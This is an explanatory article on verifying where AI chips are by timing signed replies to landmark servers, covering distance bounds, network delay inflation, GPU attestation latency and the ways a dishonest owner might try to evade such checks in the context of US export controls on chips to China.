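# Delay-Based Location Verification of AI Chips

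## What location verification measures and why it is wanted for AI chips

Delay-based location verification checks roughly where an AI chip is by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. These chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Data centres often house thousands of them. Interest in checking their location comes mainly from US restrictions on exporting the most capable chips to China and some other countries.

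To check a company's claim that a chip is in a Tokyo data centre, for example, a trusted server in Osaka sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number, and records the time. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. The server then calculates how long the exchange took and confirms that the signature comes from the right chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly cannot be far away.

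*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, uses real network measurements for this pair of cities. A message between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, or about 9.3 milliseconds there and back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China.

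The trusted server is called a *landmark server*, or landmark, and its operator knows exactly where it is. The *round-trip time* (RTT) is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply. The landmark measures it on its own clock, so nobody has to trust a clock inside the chip. *Attestation* is the chip's signed proof of its identity and state. Without it, a quick reply could come from any machine the owner had put in Tokyo.

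The *host* is the server, with its processor and network card, in which the chip sits. Messages to and from the chip pass through the host, which normally belongs to the party under suspicion. A dishonest owner can program the host to delay or drop a reply, but cannot make a reply arrive sooner than the distance permits. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking GPUs that customers rent from cloud providers, therefore treats round-trip time as one-sided evidence. A short time shows that the machine is near the landmark, but a long time does not show that it is outside a forbidden region, because the host may have added the delay.

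A check therefore has two possible results. A chip is *cleared* if the measured distances rule out every restricted place. Otherwise it is *not cleared*, but this does not show that anyone has moved it.

In IAPS's second example, the Japanese buyer resells the chip to a Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. A message from there to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds one way, so the chip can be at most 4,848 km from Osaka. This limit is much larger than the actual distance of about 1,400 km because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers most of China and all of Japan, and a chip that was actually in Tokyo could produce the same delay if its connection were very poor. IAPS concludes only that the chip could be in China and merits further investigation.

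Strictly speaking, the Tokyo chip is not cleared either if North Korea counts as a restricted place, because part of North Korea lies within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS dismisses this possibility because North Korea is so poorly connected to the internet that a reply from there in under 5 milliseconds is extremely unlikely. That inference is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the network as well as the measured time.

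### The export-control problem

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers these export controls, can make a licence depend on where the chips are going and who will use them. Tracking the chips after delivery is much harder. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, wrote in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

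The seller often knows little more. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a trade in which some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors and a diffuse global network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. BIS guidance requires them to follow up on warning signs and forbids them from deliberately avoiding information. But tracing chips that already belong to a foreign company may require access to that company's records, and perhaps an inspection abroad, which is impractical without its government's cooperation.

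Smugglers exploit this gap. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. AI Frontiers reported a very rough estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 100,000 GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions.

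BIS's conventional checks each have a weakness. Exporters and their customers can forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but so laborious and costly that they would reserve them for high-risk exports. They also say that BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap.

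A recent case shows how a visit can fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with a scheme in which a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went to China (WTOP, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). One of the men has since pleaded guilty, and according to the indictment, he helped stage "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

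The dummies carried copied labels and serial-number stickers, which an inspector would normally read. But a dummy cannot sign a challenge, because it does not hold the chip's secret key. This is a large part of the appeal of attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it even in physical inspections, because when the chip is powered on, attestation confirms its identity more strongly than the serial number does.

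Timing the signed reply also verifies the chip's location without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald propose that a regulator first use delay measurements to check many chips, then follow up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. IAPS also mentions stronger responses, such as chips that lose some or all of their functions when their location can't be verified, but this would require mechanisms on the chip beyond the timing check.

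Members of Congress have proposed a location-verification requirement in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the US to supply location information through its Fleet Intelligence software, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

### Three different questions about location

"Location verification" can refer to any of three questions, which people often confuse:

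- Where is this chip?
- Is this chip at the site its owner declared?
- Is this chip outside every restricted country?

They call for very different degrees of precision, and a measurement that settles one may be nearly useless for another.

The hardest task is finding a chip with no prior idea of where it might be, which IAPS calls the General Geolocation Problem. The verifier has to combine distances from several landmarks and narrow the result to a useful area. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the circumstances, and the better figures require landmarks in excellent positions. Geolocation could be used to find large unreported clusters of chips, which might be training an AI model, but IAPS thinks this impractical if the location is uncertain by more than several kilometres.

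The verifier can check whether the measured times fit a chip's declared site, which might come from a central registry that lists each chip's buyer and place of installation. A fit proves little when the possible area is large. The circle of radius 933 km around Osaka contains the declared data centre in Tokyo, but it also contains Nagoya and Seoul, so a chip in either city could pass. To confirm that the chip is in Tokyo, the verifier needs a landmark much closer to the site and a reply quick enough to exclude other cities.

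Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country takes the least precision. IAPS treats this as a separate and narrower task, the Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem. One quick reply to one landmark is enough, provided that the distance limit is shorter than the landmark's distance to the nearest restricted border. The verifier does not need to know which country the chip is in. The measurement from Osaka leaves the chip's position uncertain by hundreds of kilometres, too much to distinguish Tokyo from Seoul, but it still supports the conclusion that the chip is not in China.

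The tolerable error depends on the distance to that border. IAPS expects several landmarks each to be enough for South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because those regions are far from China and Russia. Gdańsk, in Poland, is much harder because the Russian city of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km away. At a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, a landmark in Gdańsk would have to receive the chip's reply within 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad as its location. Checking for smuggling near a border therefore requires almost as much precision as confirming a declared site.

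The questions also differ in what a dishonest owner gains by slowing the replies. Extra delay enlarges the area where the chip could be. This makes a false claim easier to sustain if the verifier asks only whether the declared site is inside that area. If the verifier asks whether the area excludes China, an owner who adds delay only loses the chance of being cleared. IAPS therefore considers the anti-smuggling version harder to manipulate. It thinks this version is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that the general version still needs work.

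### Chips in transit, in storage and in remote use

A timing check works only on a chip that is switched on, connected to a network and able to answer. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this excludes the whole period between export and installation. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply to a challenge, so the check cannot detect a diversion while it is under way. This gap matters because smuggling typically happens in transit along established trade routes, according to the investigations that Transformer cites.

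The method can still detect a diversion after it happens. If the new owner installs the chip in Shanghai and lets it respond, the reply will arrive too late to confirm that the chip is in an approved location. If the new owner never lets it respond, the missing reply is informative only if someone keeps a record of which chips exist and when they should have entered service. Even then, the chip may be silent because it is awaiting installation, under repair, or cut off by a network fault.

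This limits what a delay check could have done in the Super Micro case, where the servers were supposedly in storage. Neither a genuine server in storage nor a dummy would respond to the check, so timing alone would have exposed the substitution only if the inspector had asked somebody to connect the machines and switch them on.

An owner can also disconnect chips that have been responding for months. IAPS says regulators should watch for this and for a sudden change in a chip's usual response time, which might mean somebody has moved it. It might equally mean the data centre has changed its network connection. Both signs justify an inquiry, but they don't show the chip's new location.

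Remote use is a different kind of gap, because even a correct location measurement can fail to reveal the violation. A company in China can use a chip without possessing it by renting computing capacity in a data centre abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of new US regulations, notes that companies based in restricted countries have done so, including in Southeast Asia. Burga, defending the privacy of delay-based verification, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what the customer does with the chip. This privacy benefits an honest owner, but it also means the check cannot identify a forbidden customer.

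BIS addressed remote access in a rule released on 16 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a party knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later starts to serve such customers. A chip in Malaysia could therefore pass every location check and still come to need a new authorisation.

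To police that kind of use, BIS relies on the data centre's knowledge of its customers. Under the rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether companies from the restricted countries own or control them. BIS had already taken a similar approach to chips that it allows into China. The licence conditions it published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require the final recipient to screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

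## From round-trip time to a distance limit

A landmark's clock runs while three things happen: the challenge travels to the chip, the chip computes its answer, and the answer travels back. Let *d* be the chip's distance from the landmark, *p* the time it spends computing, and *v* the highest speed at which a signal can travel. Each journey takes at least *d*/*v*, so

RTT ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*

Solving for *d* gives the *distance bound*, the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

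*d* ≤ *v* × (RTT − *p*) / 2

IAPS writes this as D = T × 200, where T is the one-way time in milliseconds (ms) and D is the distance in kilometres. This version ignores *p* and sets *v* to the speed of light in optical fibre. In practice T is half the round-trip time, because the landmark uses only its own clock.

The formula gives a maximum distance but no minimum, so only a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. At a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, a 40 ms round trip is consistent with any distance from zero to 4,000 km.

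Subtracting too much computing time from the round-trip time can produce a limit shorter than the chip's true distance. Suppose a chip model usually takes 3 ms to sign a challenge but can do it in 1 ms under good conditions, and a reply comes back after 10 ms. At fibre speed, subtracting 1 ms gives a limit of 900 km. Subtracting the usual 3 ms gives 700 km, which would be wrong for a chip that was 850 km away and signed quickly.

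A verifier should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which any chip of that model could answer, even one its owner has tuned for speed. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but it enlarges the distance limit by 100 km for every millisecond the chip spends signing. Signing time depends on the chip's security hardware.

### Choosing the signal speed

In a vacuum, light travels at about 300,000 km per second, or 300 km per millisecond. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so 1 ms of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 150 km. Glass slows light by about a third, to about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, so 1 ms of round-trip time there corresponds to 100 km.

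*Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a paper on internet routes that look independent but share infrastructure, gives the speed of light in fibre as roughly 204,000 km per second. At that speed, 1 ms of round-trip time corresponds to 102 km, so the round figure of 100 km is about 2% too low for a strict limit.

The choice of speed changes the result of IAPS's example, in which a landmark in Osaka times a chip in Tokyo (4.665 ms one way) and another in Shanghai (24.24 ms one way):

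| Assumed top speed | Worth of 1 ms of RTT | Limit for the Tokyo chip | Limit for the Shanghai chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, rounded (200,000 km/s) | 100 km | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Fibre, more exact (204,000 km/s) | 102 km | 952 km | 4,945 km |
| Vacuum (300,000 km/s) | 150 km | 1,400 km | 7,272 km |

The Shanghai chip is not cleared at any speed. For the Tokyo chip, the result depends on which part of China the verifier wants to exclude. Shanghai is roughly 1,365 km from Osaka, well outside both fibre limits, but the nearest part of China is only about 957 km away, in a strip of Jilin province near where China, Russia and North Korea meet.

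The rounded fibre limit excludes that strip by 24 km, but the more exact limit excludes it by only about 5 km, which is less than the uncertainty in the landmark's location within Osaka. IAPS's times also come from pings, short test messages that the receiver returns immediately, so they include no time for signing. If signing added 1 ms and the verifier did not subtract it, the rounded limit would grow to 1,033 km and include part of China.

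IAPS's conclusion that it is implausible for the chip to be in China still seems reasonable, since probably nobody has laid a straight cable from rural Jilin across the Sea of Japan to Osaka. But the timing alone barely supports this conclusion, which relies on that judgement about cables.

At the speed of light in a vacuum, the 9.3 ms round trip gives a distance limit that extends about 35 km beyond Shanghai. A round trip of 9.1 ms or less would have excluded Shanghai, and one of 6.4 ms or less would have excluded all of China. To travel to Shanghai and back in 9.3 ms, a signal would have to cross the sea in almost a straight line at more than 97% of the speed of light, which is impossible in ordinary fibre.

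However, a distance limit calculated at fibre speed can fail because some links can be faster than ordinary fibre. These include hollow-core fibre (in which light travels through air or a vacuum), microwave links between towers and laser links between satellites. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2015) reports a microwave round trip of 8.5 ms between the New York and Chicago stock exchanges, only 0.6 ms more than light would need in a vacuum. At fibre speed, 8.5 ms gives a limit of 850 km, but the exchanges are nearly 1,200 km apart.

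A distance limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum holds whatever equipment the owner has. But it is 50% larger than one based on fibre speed, so more honest owners' chips would fail to be cleared, perhaps including most of those in IAPS's early experiments. IAPS uses fibre speed for now. It doubts that an owner could gain much from a radio or laser link, because switching between fibre and another medium at each end takes time, and it suggests that network records might reveal the unusual route. If such links became a serious concern, IAPS would switch to vacuum speed.

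That choice is defensible for a screening tool that picks out chips for further inquiry, but harder to defend if the verifier wants proof that holds up even against a government or a large company, which could afford a fast link.

### Why replies take longer than light needs

*Delay inflation* is the excess of a measured delay over the least time light would need to cover the straight-line distance. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so a round trip would take light 2.7 ms in a vacuum and 4 ms in a perfectly straight fibre. The measured round trip between data centres in the two cities is 9.3 ms, more than twice the fibre figure, even though the route is short and both cities are large and well connected.

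Much of the excess comes from the cables. Bozkurt, Aguirre and colleagues (2017), in *Why Is the Internet so Slow?!*, obtained the fibre lengths of three research networks, Internet2 and ESnet in the United States and GÉANT in Europe. For every pair of sites, they calculated how long light would take to travel the shortest route along the fibre. The median was 2.6 times the vacuum minimum for Internet2, 2.7 times for ESnet and 3.6 times for GÉANT.

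The slower speed of light in glass accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in each case. The rest comes from the length of the fibre, which was typically 1.7 to 2.4 times the direct distance between two sites. Roads between the same sites were much closer in length to the direct distance, so terrain can't explain most of the extra fibre.

The landing points of undersea cables affect how far traffic travels. According to Singla and colleagues, all the transatlantic connections in their data reached Europe in the north, so traffic from the eastern United States to Portugal then had to travel south.

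Traffic also takes detours between networks. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to share information about which destinations they can reach. The protocol does not choose the fastest route. *Latency-Aware Inter-domain Routing* (2024) explains that network operators often prefer to send traffic through their customers, then through networks with which they exchange traffic as equals, and last through providers they have to pay.

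The same paper describes a case involving Microsoft's Azure cloud and Angola Cables, an internet provider. Their networks connect in both São Paulo and Johannesburg. Angola Cables has its own direct submarine cable between South America and Africa, but Azure does not. Keeping traffic on a cloud company's private network is normally faster, but in this case the protocol missed a shorter route.

Such detours can be long. Singla and colleagues observed messages between eastern China and Taiwan travelling through California. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then go back through Stockholm to Helsinki before leaving for America. That route covers 11,050 km, compared with a direct distance of about 7,500 km.

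Queues add a more variable delay. A router that receives more traffic than it can forward briefly holds some of it back. Bozkurt and colleagues examined connections between a large content-delivery company and ordinary internet users over 24 hours, comparing the fastest and slowest round trips for each pair within the same two hours. The median difference reached 9 ms at peak times in the central United States and about 25 ms in Great Britain. At the speed of light in fibre, an extra 9 ms of round-trip time adds 900 km to the apparent distance.

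The access link, the last stretch between a user and the wider network, adds more delay. Bozkurt and colleagues asked 678 students on an online course to time connections from their own computers. The fastest ping took a median of 3.76 times as long as light would take on company and university networks, compared with 5.2 times on DSL telephone lines and 5.4 on mobile connections. AI chips are usually in data centres with good connections, so this delay should be smaller for them than for home computers.

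Each router and firewall along the route adds delay because it takes time to process the message. Many machines also give pings a low priority, a problem that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes in its own measurements. IAPS recommends connecting landmarks directly to data-centre fibre, with as few routing devices in between as possible. An extra half a millisecond adds 50 km to the distance limit whether the chip is 20 km or 2,000 km away, so equipment delay matters most at short distances.

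Finally, the reply may take a different route from the challenge. If the challenge takes 4 ms and the reply takes 8 ms, the round trip is 12 ms and the fibre limit is 1,200 km. The outward time alone would have shown that the chip was within 800 km, but the landmark can measure only the total. The limit is looser when the routes are unequal, but it still holds, because half the total time is always at least as long as the shorter journey.

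### Measurements of delay inflation

Bozkurt and colleagues carried out their main study in 2016. They used 102 locations of PlanetLab, a research network made up mostly of university machines, to contact popular websites from 138 countries. They pinged each server 30 times and divided the fastest round-trip time by the time light in a vacuum would take to travel the direct distance there and back. The median ratio was 3.1.

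They did not know for certain where the websites' servers were, so they took a majority vote among six commercial location databases. The choice of database hardly affected the median ratio, which stayed between 3.0 and 3.1. The 95th percentile ranged from 10.4 to 12.0, depending on the database.

With a ratio of 3.1, the fibre formula returns about twice the true distance and the vacuum formula about three times. A chip would typically have to be within about 480 km of the landmark for the fibre formula to rule out its being across a border 1,000 km away, or within about 320 km for the vacuum formula.

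These figures are only a rough guide for chip checks, because most of the study's connections were very long, with a median direct distance of about 7,000 km. Singla and colleagues found higher ratios over short distances. However, a verifier can choose well-connected sites for its landmarks.

Bozkurt and colleagues also took measurements between probes of RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, typically in homes. The operators know the probes' positions to within 1 km, so these measurements did not rely on location databases. The researchers sent pings every 30 minutes for 24 hours and kept the fastest for each pair, but the median ratios were still between 7.2 and 11.6, depending on the type of connection. They attribute the difference from PlanetLab mainly to home networks and to longer routes between arbitrary pairs of devices. A public network of home probes is therefore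 a poor substitute for landmarks in data centres, unless a probe is very close to the chip.

Qian, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide newer data in *Aspen*, a paper on keeping copies of a database in agreement. They measured delays between 12 Google Cloud regions in North America, sending 600 pings in each direction between every pair over ten minutes. A round trip between Google's sites in Iowa and Las Vegas, about 1,760 km apart, took 41.7 ms, or about 3.6 times the vacuum minimum. Good equipment at both ends evidently does not remove the inflation.

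Relaying the same message through Salt Lake City cut the time to 29.0 ms, about 2.5 times the minimum. Qian and colleagues found a faster relay for 12 of the 66 pairs. The usual delay between two locations may therefore be well above what someone could achieve by choosing a better route.

Typical internet speed is not a physical limit, since signals can travel faster, so using it can make the distance limit too short. *Towards IP geolocation using delay and topology measurements* (Katz-Bassett, John and colleagues, 2006) proposed a working speed of 4/9 of the speed of light, or about 133,000 km per second. At that speed, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 67 km. For the Tokyo chip, this would shrink the limit from 933 km to 622 km, well short of China.

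The rule allows for real traffic being slower than light in a straight fibre, but some routes are faster than it assumes. By 2010, the fibre route between the New York and Chicago exchanges had a round trip of 13.1 ms, according to Singla and colleagues. At 4/9 of light speed, that gives a limit of 873 km, although the exchanges are nearly 1,200 km apart. A landmark in New York using the rule would have wrongly excluded a machine in Chicago, even without microwave links or unusual fibre.

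The rule, or a curve fitted to measured delays and distances, may work well for estimating the position of an ordinary web server. But an owner who wants to hide a chip can rent a private line on a direct route, so the verifier should assume the fastest line the owner could obtain.

At the opposite extreme, the delay between two cities can be almost useless for estimating their distance. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, Slovakia. Shanghai is about 870 km from Seoul, and Bratislava is about 8,200 km away. The Shanghai figure is around 60 times the minimum set by the speed of light in a vacuum, while the Bratislava figure is a little over six times the minimum.

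At fibre speed, both delays give a limit of about 35,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so neither delay rules out any location. The same is true of any round trip longer than 200 ms at fibre speed, or 133 ms at vacuum speed.

IAPS does not explain the Seoul–Shanghai delay. Singla and colleagues also found much longer delays to web servers in China than in the other seven countries they compared, and could not determine why. Slow connections out of China would make a smuggled chip less likely to pass a check by accident, but they would not stop an owner with access to a faster connection.

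### Keeping the fastest of many replies

A verifier can reduce the effect of queues by sending many challenges and using only the fastest reply. Suppose five round trips take 9.8, 9.3, 14.1, 9.4 and 11.0 ms. At fibre speed, these times put the chip within 980, 930, 1,410, 940 and 1,100 km of the verifier. If the chip has not moved, all five limits hold, so the verifier can use the smallest, 930 km.

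Using the average time would give a limit of 1,072 km, which is also correct but less useful. IAPS used average times in its Tokyo example, so using the minimum would probably have given a limit somewhat below 933 km.

A few dozen pings between well-connected machines seem to be enough to deal with brief queues. In the PlanetLab measurements by Bozkurt and colleagues, the second-slowest of the 30 pings was typically only 1.1% slower than the fastest. Repetition reduced the inflation very little, because nearly all of it came from long cables, roundabout routes and equipment, which affected every ping. Repetition also cannot remove a delay that a host adds equally to every reply.

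Measuring over a longer period can help when the route changes. Six of the links that Qian and colleagues measured changed route within ten minutes, and a verifier that measured only the slower route would get an unnecessarily large distance limit. But a chip that answered quickly from Tokyo in March may be in Shanghai by June, so each minimum round-trip time should cover a period too short for anyone to move the chip and install it elsewhere.

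The method also does not protect against errors that make a reply seem too fast. A faulty landmark clock, too large a deduction for signing time, or a wrong landmark position can produce a false limit, and choosing the minimum tends to select those results.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes such a case. The researchers timed connections from 169 RIPE Atlas probes to a rented Nvidia B200, an AI chip. One probe reported a round trip of less than 1 ms, although its registered position was too far away for this to be physically possible. The researchers attributed this to an error in the registered position. If they had trusted that position, they would have placed the chip within 100 km of the wrong location.

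They discarded that probe because its result conflicted with the others. The nearest remaining probe had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which put the chip within 79 km of it at fibre speed, or about 119 km at vacuum speed. In another test, 30 landmarks responded and the tightest limit was 3,168 km.

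## Making sure the reply comes from the right chip

The RIPE Atlas probes that located the rented B200 timed replies from an open network port on the machine, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. Strictly speaking, they located the machine, not the GPU inside it. An ordinary ping has the same limitation, because it times whatever computer answers at an internet address.

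A location check therefore needs a reply that only the right chip could have produced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual solution, in which the chip signs its timed reply with a key that no other chip has.

### The exchange step by step

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The chip signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A check then works like this:

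1. During manufacture, the chip maker installs a secret in the chip and issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The landmark generates a fresh challenge, notes the time and sends the challenge to the host.
3. The host passes the challenge to the chip, which signs it.
4. The host sends the signed reply back, and the landmark notes the time again.
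5. The landmark checks the certificate and the signature, and confirms that the reply contains the challenge it sent.

An owner could forward the challenge from Tokyo to the real chip in Shanghai and get a valid signature back. But the detour would add to the round-trip time the landmark measures, so the reply would arrive too late for the chip to pass the location check.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already have most of the security functions needed to confirm which chip sent a reply. The company's own location software relies on the same functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025).

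These GPUs sign with a separate attestation key rather than directly with the secret that Nvidia installs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the chips, explains that the GPU creates this key by combining the secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. A GPU with different firmware would therefore have a different key. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU then signs the public half of the attestation key with a permanent identity key. This lets a verifier trace the attestation key back to a genuine Nvidia chip.

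The challenge is a random number. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* specifies a length of 32 bytes, which allows more than 10^77 possible numbers, so an owner has no realistic chance of guessing the challenge and preparing a signature in advance. The GPU puts the number in a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings, then signs the report. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, checks the signature and compares the records with approved values.

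The challenge and signature matter most for a location check because they establish which chip replied. The 64 records give some assurance that nobody has altered the firmware that handles the keys. All this checking can happen after the landmark stops its clock, so a slow query to Nvidia's service does not affect the distance limit.

### The delay inside the host and the chip

Most AI chips cannot run this exchange on their own. IAPS explains that they are too specialised, so the host's main processor (CPU) handles the protocol. The challenge arrives at the host's network card, passes through the host's software and crosses an internal connection to the GPU. The GPU's security hardware signs it, and the reply returns by the same route. The landmark times the whole trip, so every step makes the chip look farther away.

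Nvidia had little reason to make GPU attestation fast, because it developed the feature for confidential computing, in which customers check a remote machine before trusting it with private data or an AI model. Nvidia says this check typically happens once, at startup. A customer can easily wait a second for it, but in a location check each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit at fibre speed.

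Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations on a server with Intel processors and a Hopper-generation Nvidia H200, and found an average of 1,161.1 ms. They ran the verifier on the same server, so this time includes no network delay. If a landmark counted all of it as travel time, the distance limit would increase by about 116,000 km, nearly three times the Earth's circumference.

That time includes the GPU's signature, collecting evidence from the CPU, checking all the evidence and returning the result. The researchers do not report how long each stage took. There seems to be no published time for the GPU's signature alone, or for any attestation on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

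Two measurements on other hardware give a rough idea of the range. In another test by Schambach and colleagues, signing a statement about a program with software on the CPU and having a server check it took an average of 14.7 ms. The reported standard deviation, 150.8 ms, is too large for 100 runs with that average, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a paper on preventing cheating in computer games, reports an average of 2,100 ms for a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component of PCs. IAPS proposes keeping AI chips' certificates in TPMs, so this slow result is relevant even though it comes from a desktop computer.

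| Process | Average time | Distance at fibre speed | Distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software signature on a CPU, including the check | 14.7 ms | 1,470 km | 2,205 km |
| Full attestation of an H200 and its CPU | 1,161.1 ms | 116,110 km | 174,165 km |
| Signed statement from a PC's TPM | 2,100 ms | 210,000 km | 315,000 km |

The landmark can deduct signing time, but only the shortest time that any chip of that model could achieve. This deduction is risky when the process is long. In IAPS's example, a round trip from Osaka to Shanghai takes about 39 ms longer than one from Osaka to Tokyo. If the landmark deducted the H200's average attestation time of 1,161 ms, an owner who made attestation 3.4% faster could make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Tokyo.

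Ordinary variation is also a problem. The standard deviation of the H200 measurements was 31.3 ms, which is worth 3,130 km at fibre speed.

The signing time a check can tolerate depends on the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted border. Suppose that border is 1,000 km away, and a message takes 1 ms to reach the chip and return. The landmark could accept up to 9 ms of signing time without deducting any of it from the measured delay. In the Tokyo example, the rounded fibre limit falls only 24 km short of the nearest part of China, which leaves about a quarter of a millisecond for signing.

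Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip makers could use a firmware update to enable automated delay-based verification. Such an update might let the GPU sign only the challenge and leave out the 64 records. Someone would have to measure whether the GPU's security hardware could then reply within a few milliseconds.

### Signing during or after the timed exchange

A landmark can also avoid the signing delay by requesting the signature later. It sends a series of challenges and receives quick, unsigned replies. The chip then signs a transcript of every challenge and reply. Signing can take several seconds without affecting the distance limit.

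Signing a transcript after the timed exchange proves less than signing within the timed interval. If the chip signs within the interval, its private key must have been within the distance limit, because nobody could have produced the reply without it. A transcript signed afterwards proves only that some machine within the limit answered the challenges and that the chip later signed a record of them. For example, if a quick reply merely repeats the challenge, a host in Tokyo can send it and then have a chip in Shanghai sign the transcript.

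To prevent this, the quick replies must depend on a secret the host does not know. The chip and the landmark could agree on a fresh secret beforehand, and the chip could answer each challenge with a few bits derived from it, as in the rapid bit exchanges of distance-bounding protocols. The chip would have to produce those bits itself, and its firmware would have to keep them from the host until the challenge arrived. The messages would still pass through the host, but the replies would not have to wait for a signature.

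IAPS proposes a slightly different sequence. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark and identifies itself with its certificate. The landmark then sends about 20 pings and uses the fastest reply.

The result depends on which machine holds the keys to the encrypted connection. If only the GPU has them, the host cannot answer the pings. But it is easier to let the host's software manage the connection, and then the pings measure the distance to the host. A host in Tokyo could use a GPU in Shanghai for the identity check and answer all the pings itself.

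IAPS seems aware of this danger. It says the CPU should only relay messages signed by the GPU, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Applying that rule to every ping would prevent the substitution, but it would also add the signing delay back into each measurement.

Another possibility is to trust part of the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier receives signed reports from the CPU and the GPU, which communicate with each other over an encrypted link. Software in an area of the CPU that the owner cannot read or alter could answer the pings quickly and confirm that it is connected to the right GPU.

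This would make the check also depend on the CPU's security. Intel acknowledges that such systems rely on the CPU's protected area to establish trust in the GPU and manage the channel between them. The timing would also limit only the distance to the CPU, not the GPU. IAPS notes that newer products place the CPU and GPU together, which limits how far apart the two can be.

### Why the chip needs no trusted clock

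The round-trip time is the difference between the landmark's two clock readings, so a clock that is an hour behind gives the same result as a correct one. The clock must run at nearly the right speed, but this is easy to achieve. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts per million would add half a microsecond to a 10 ms round trip, which is a distance error of 50 metres at fibre speed.

A system that relied on the chip's clock would be much easier to deceive. IAPS's introductory description has the chip send the landmark a message containing the current time, though IAPS adds that either side could start the exchange. If the landmark calculated the one-way delay from that timestamp, an owner could make the chip appear 2,000 km closer by setting its clock 10 ms ahead.

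The chip does not need a clock to show that its reply is recent, because it could not have signed the challenge before the landmark created it. O'Gara and colleagues mention a secure clock near the chip only for satellite methods, where it might help detect old signals that someone has recorded and resent.

The landmark's clock does need protection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a cyberattack on the clock could make the landmark report false delays. They recommend using many well-secured landmarks and repeating the measurements.

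### Keeping the key inside the chip

Everything so far assumes that the private key cannot leave the chip. A timely signature proves that the key was within the distance limit, and the verifier infers that the chip was there too. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this inference fails if an owner can read the key and load it onto another chip, which could then answer landmarks from a permitted location. IAPS makes the same assumption and says that the cryptographic side of location verification still has many open questions.

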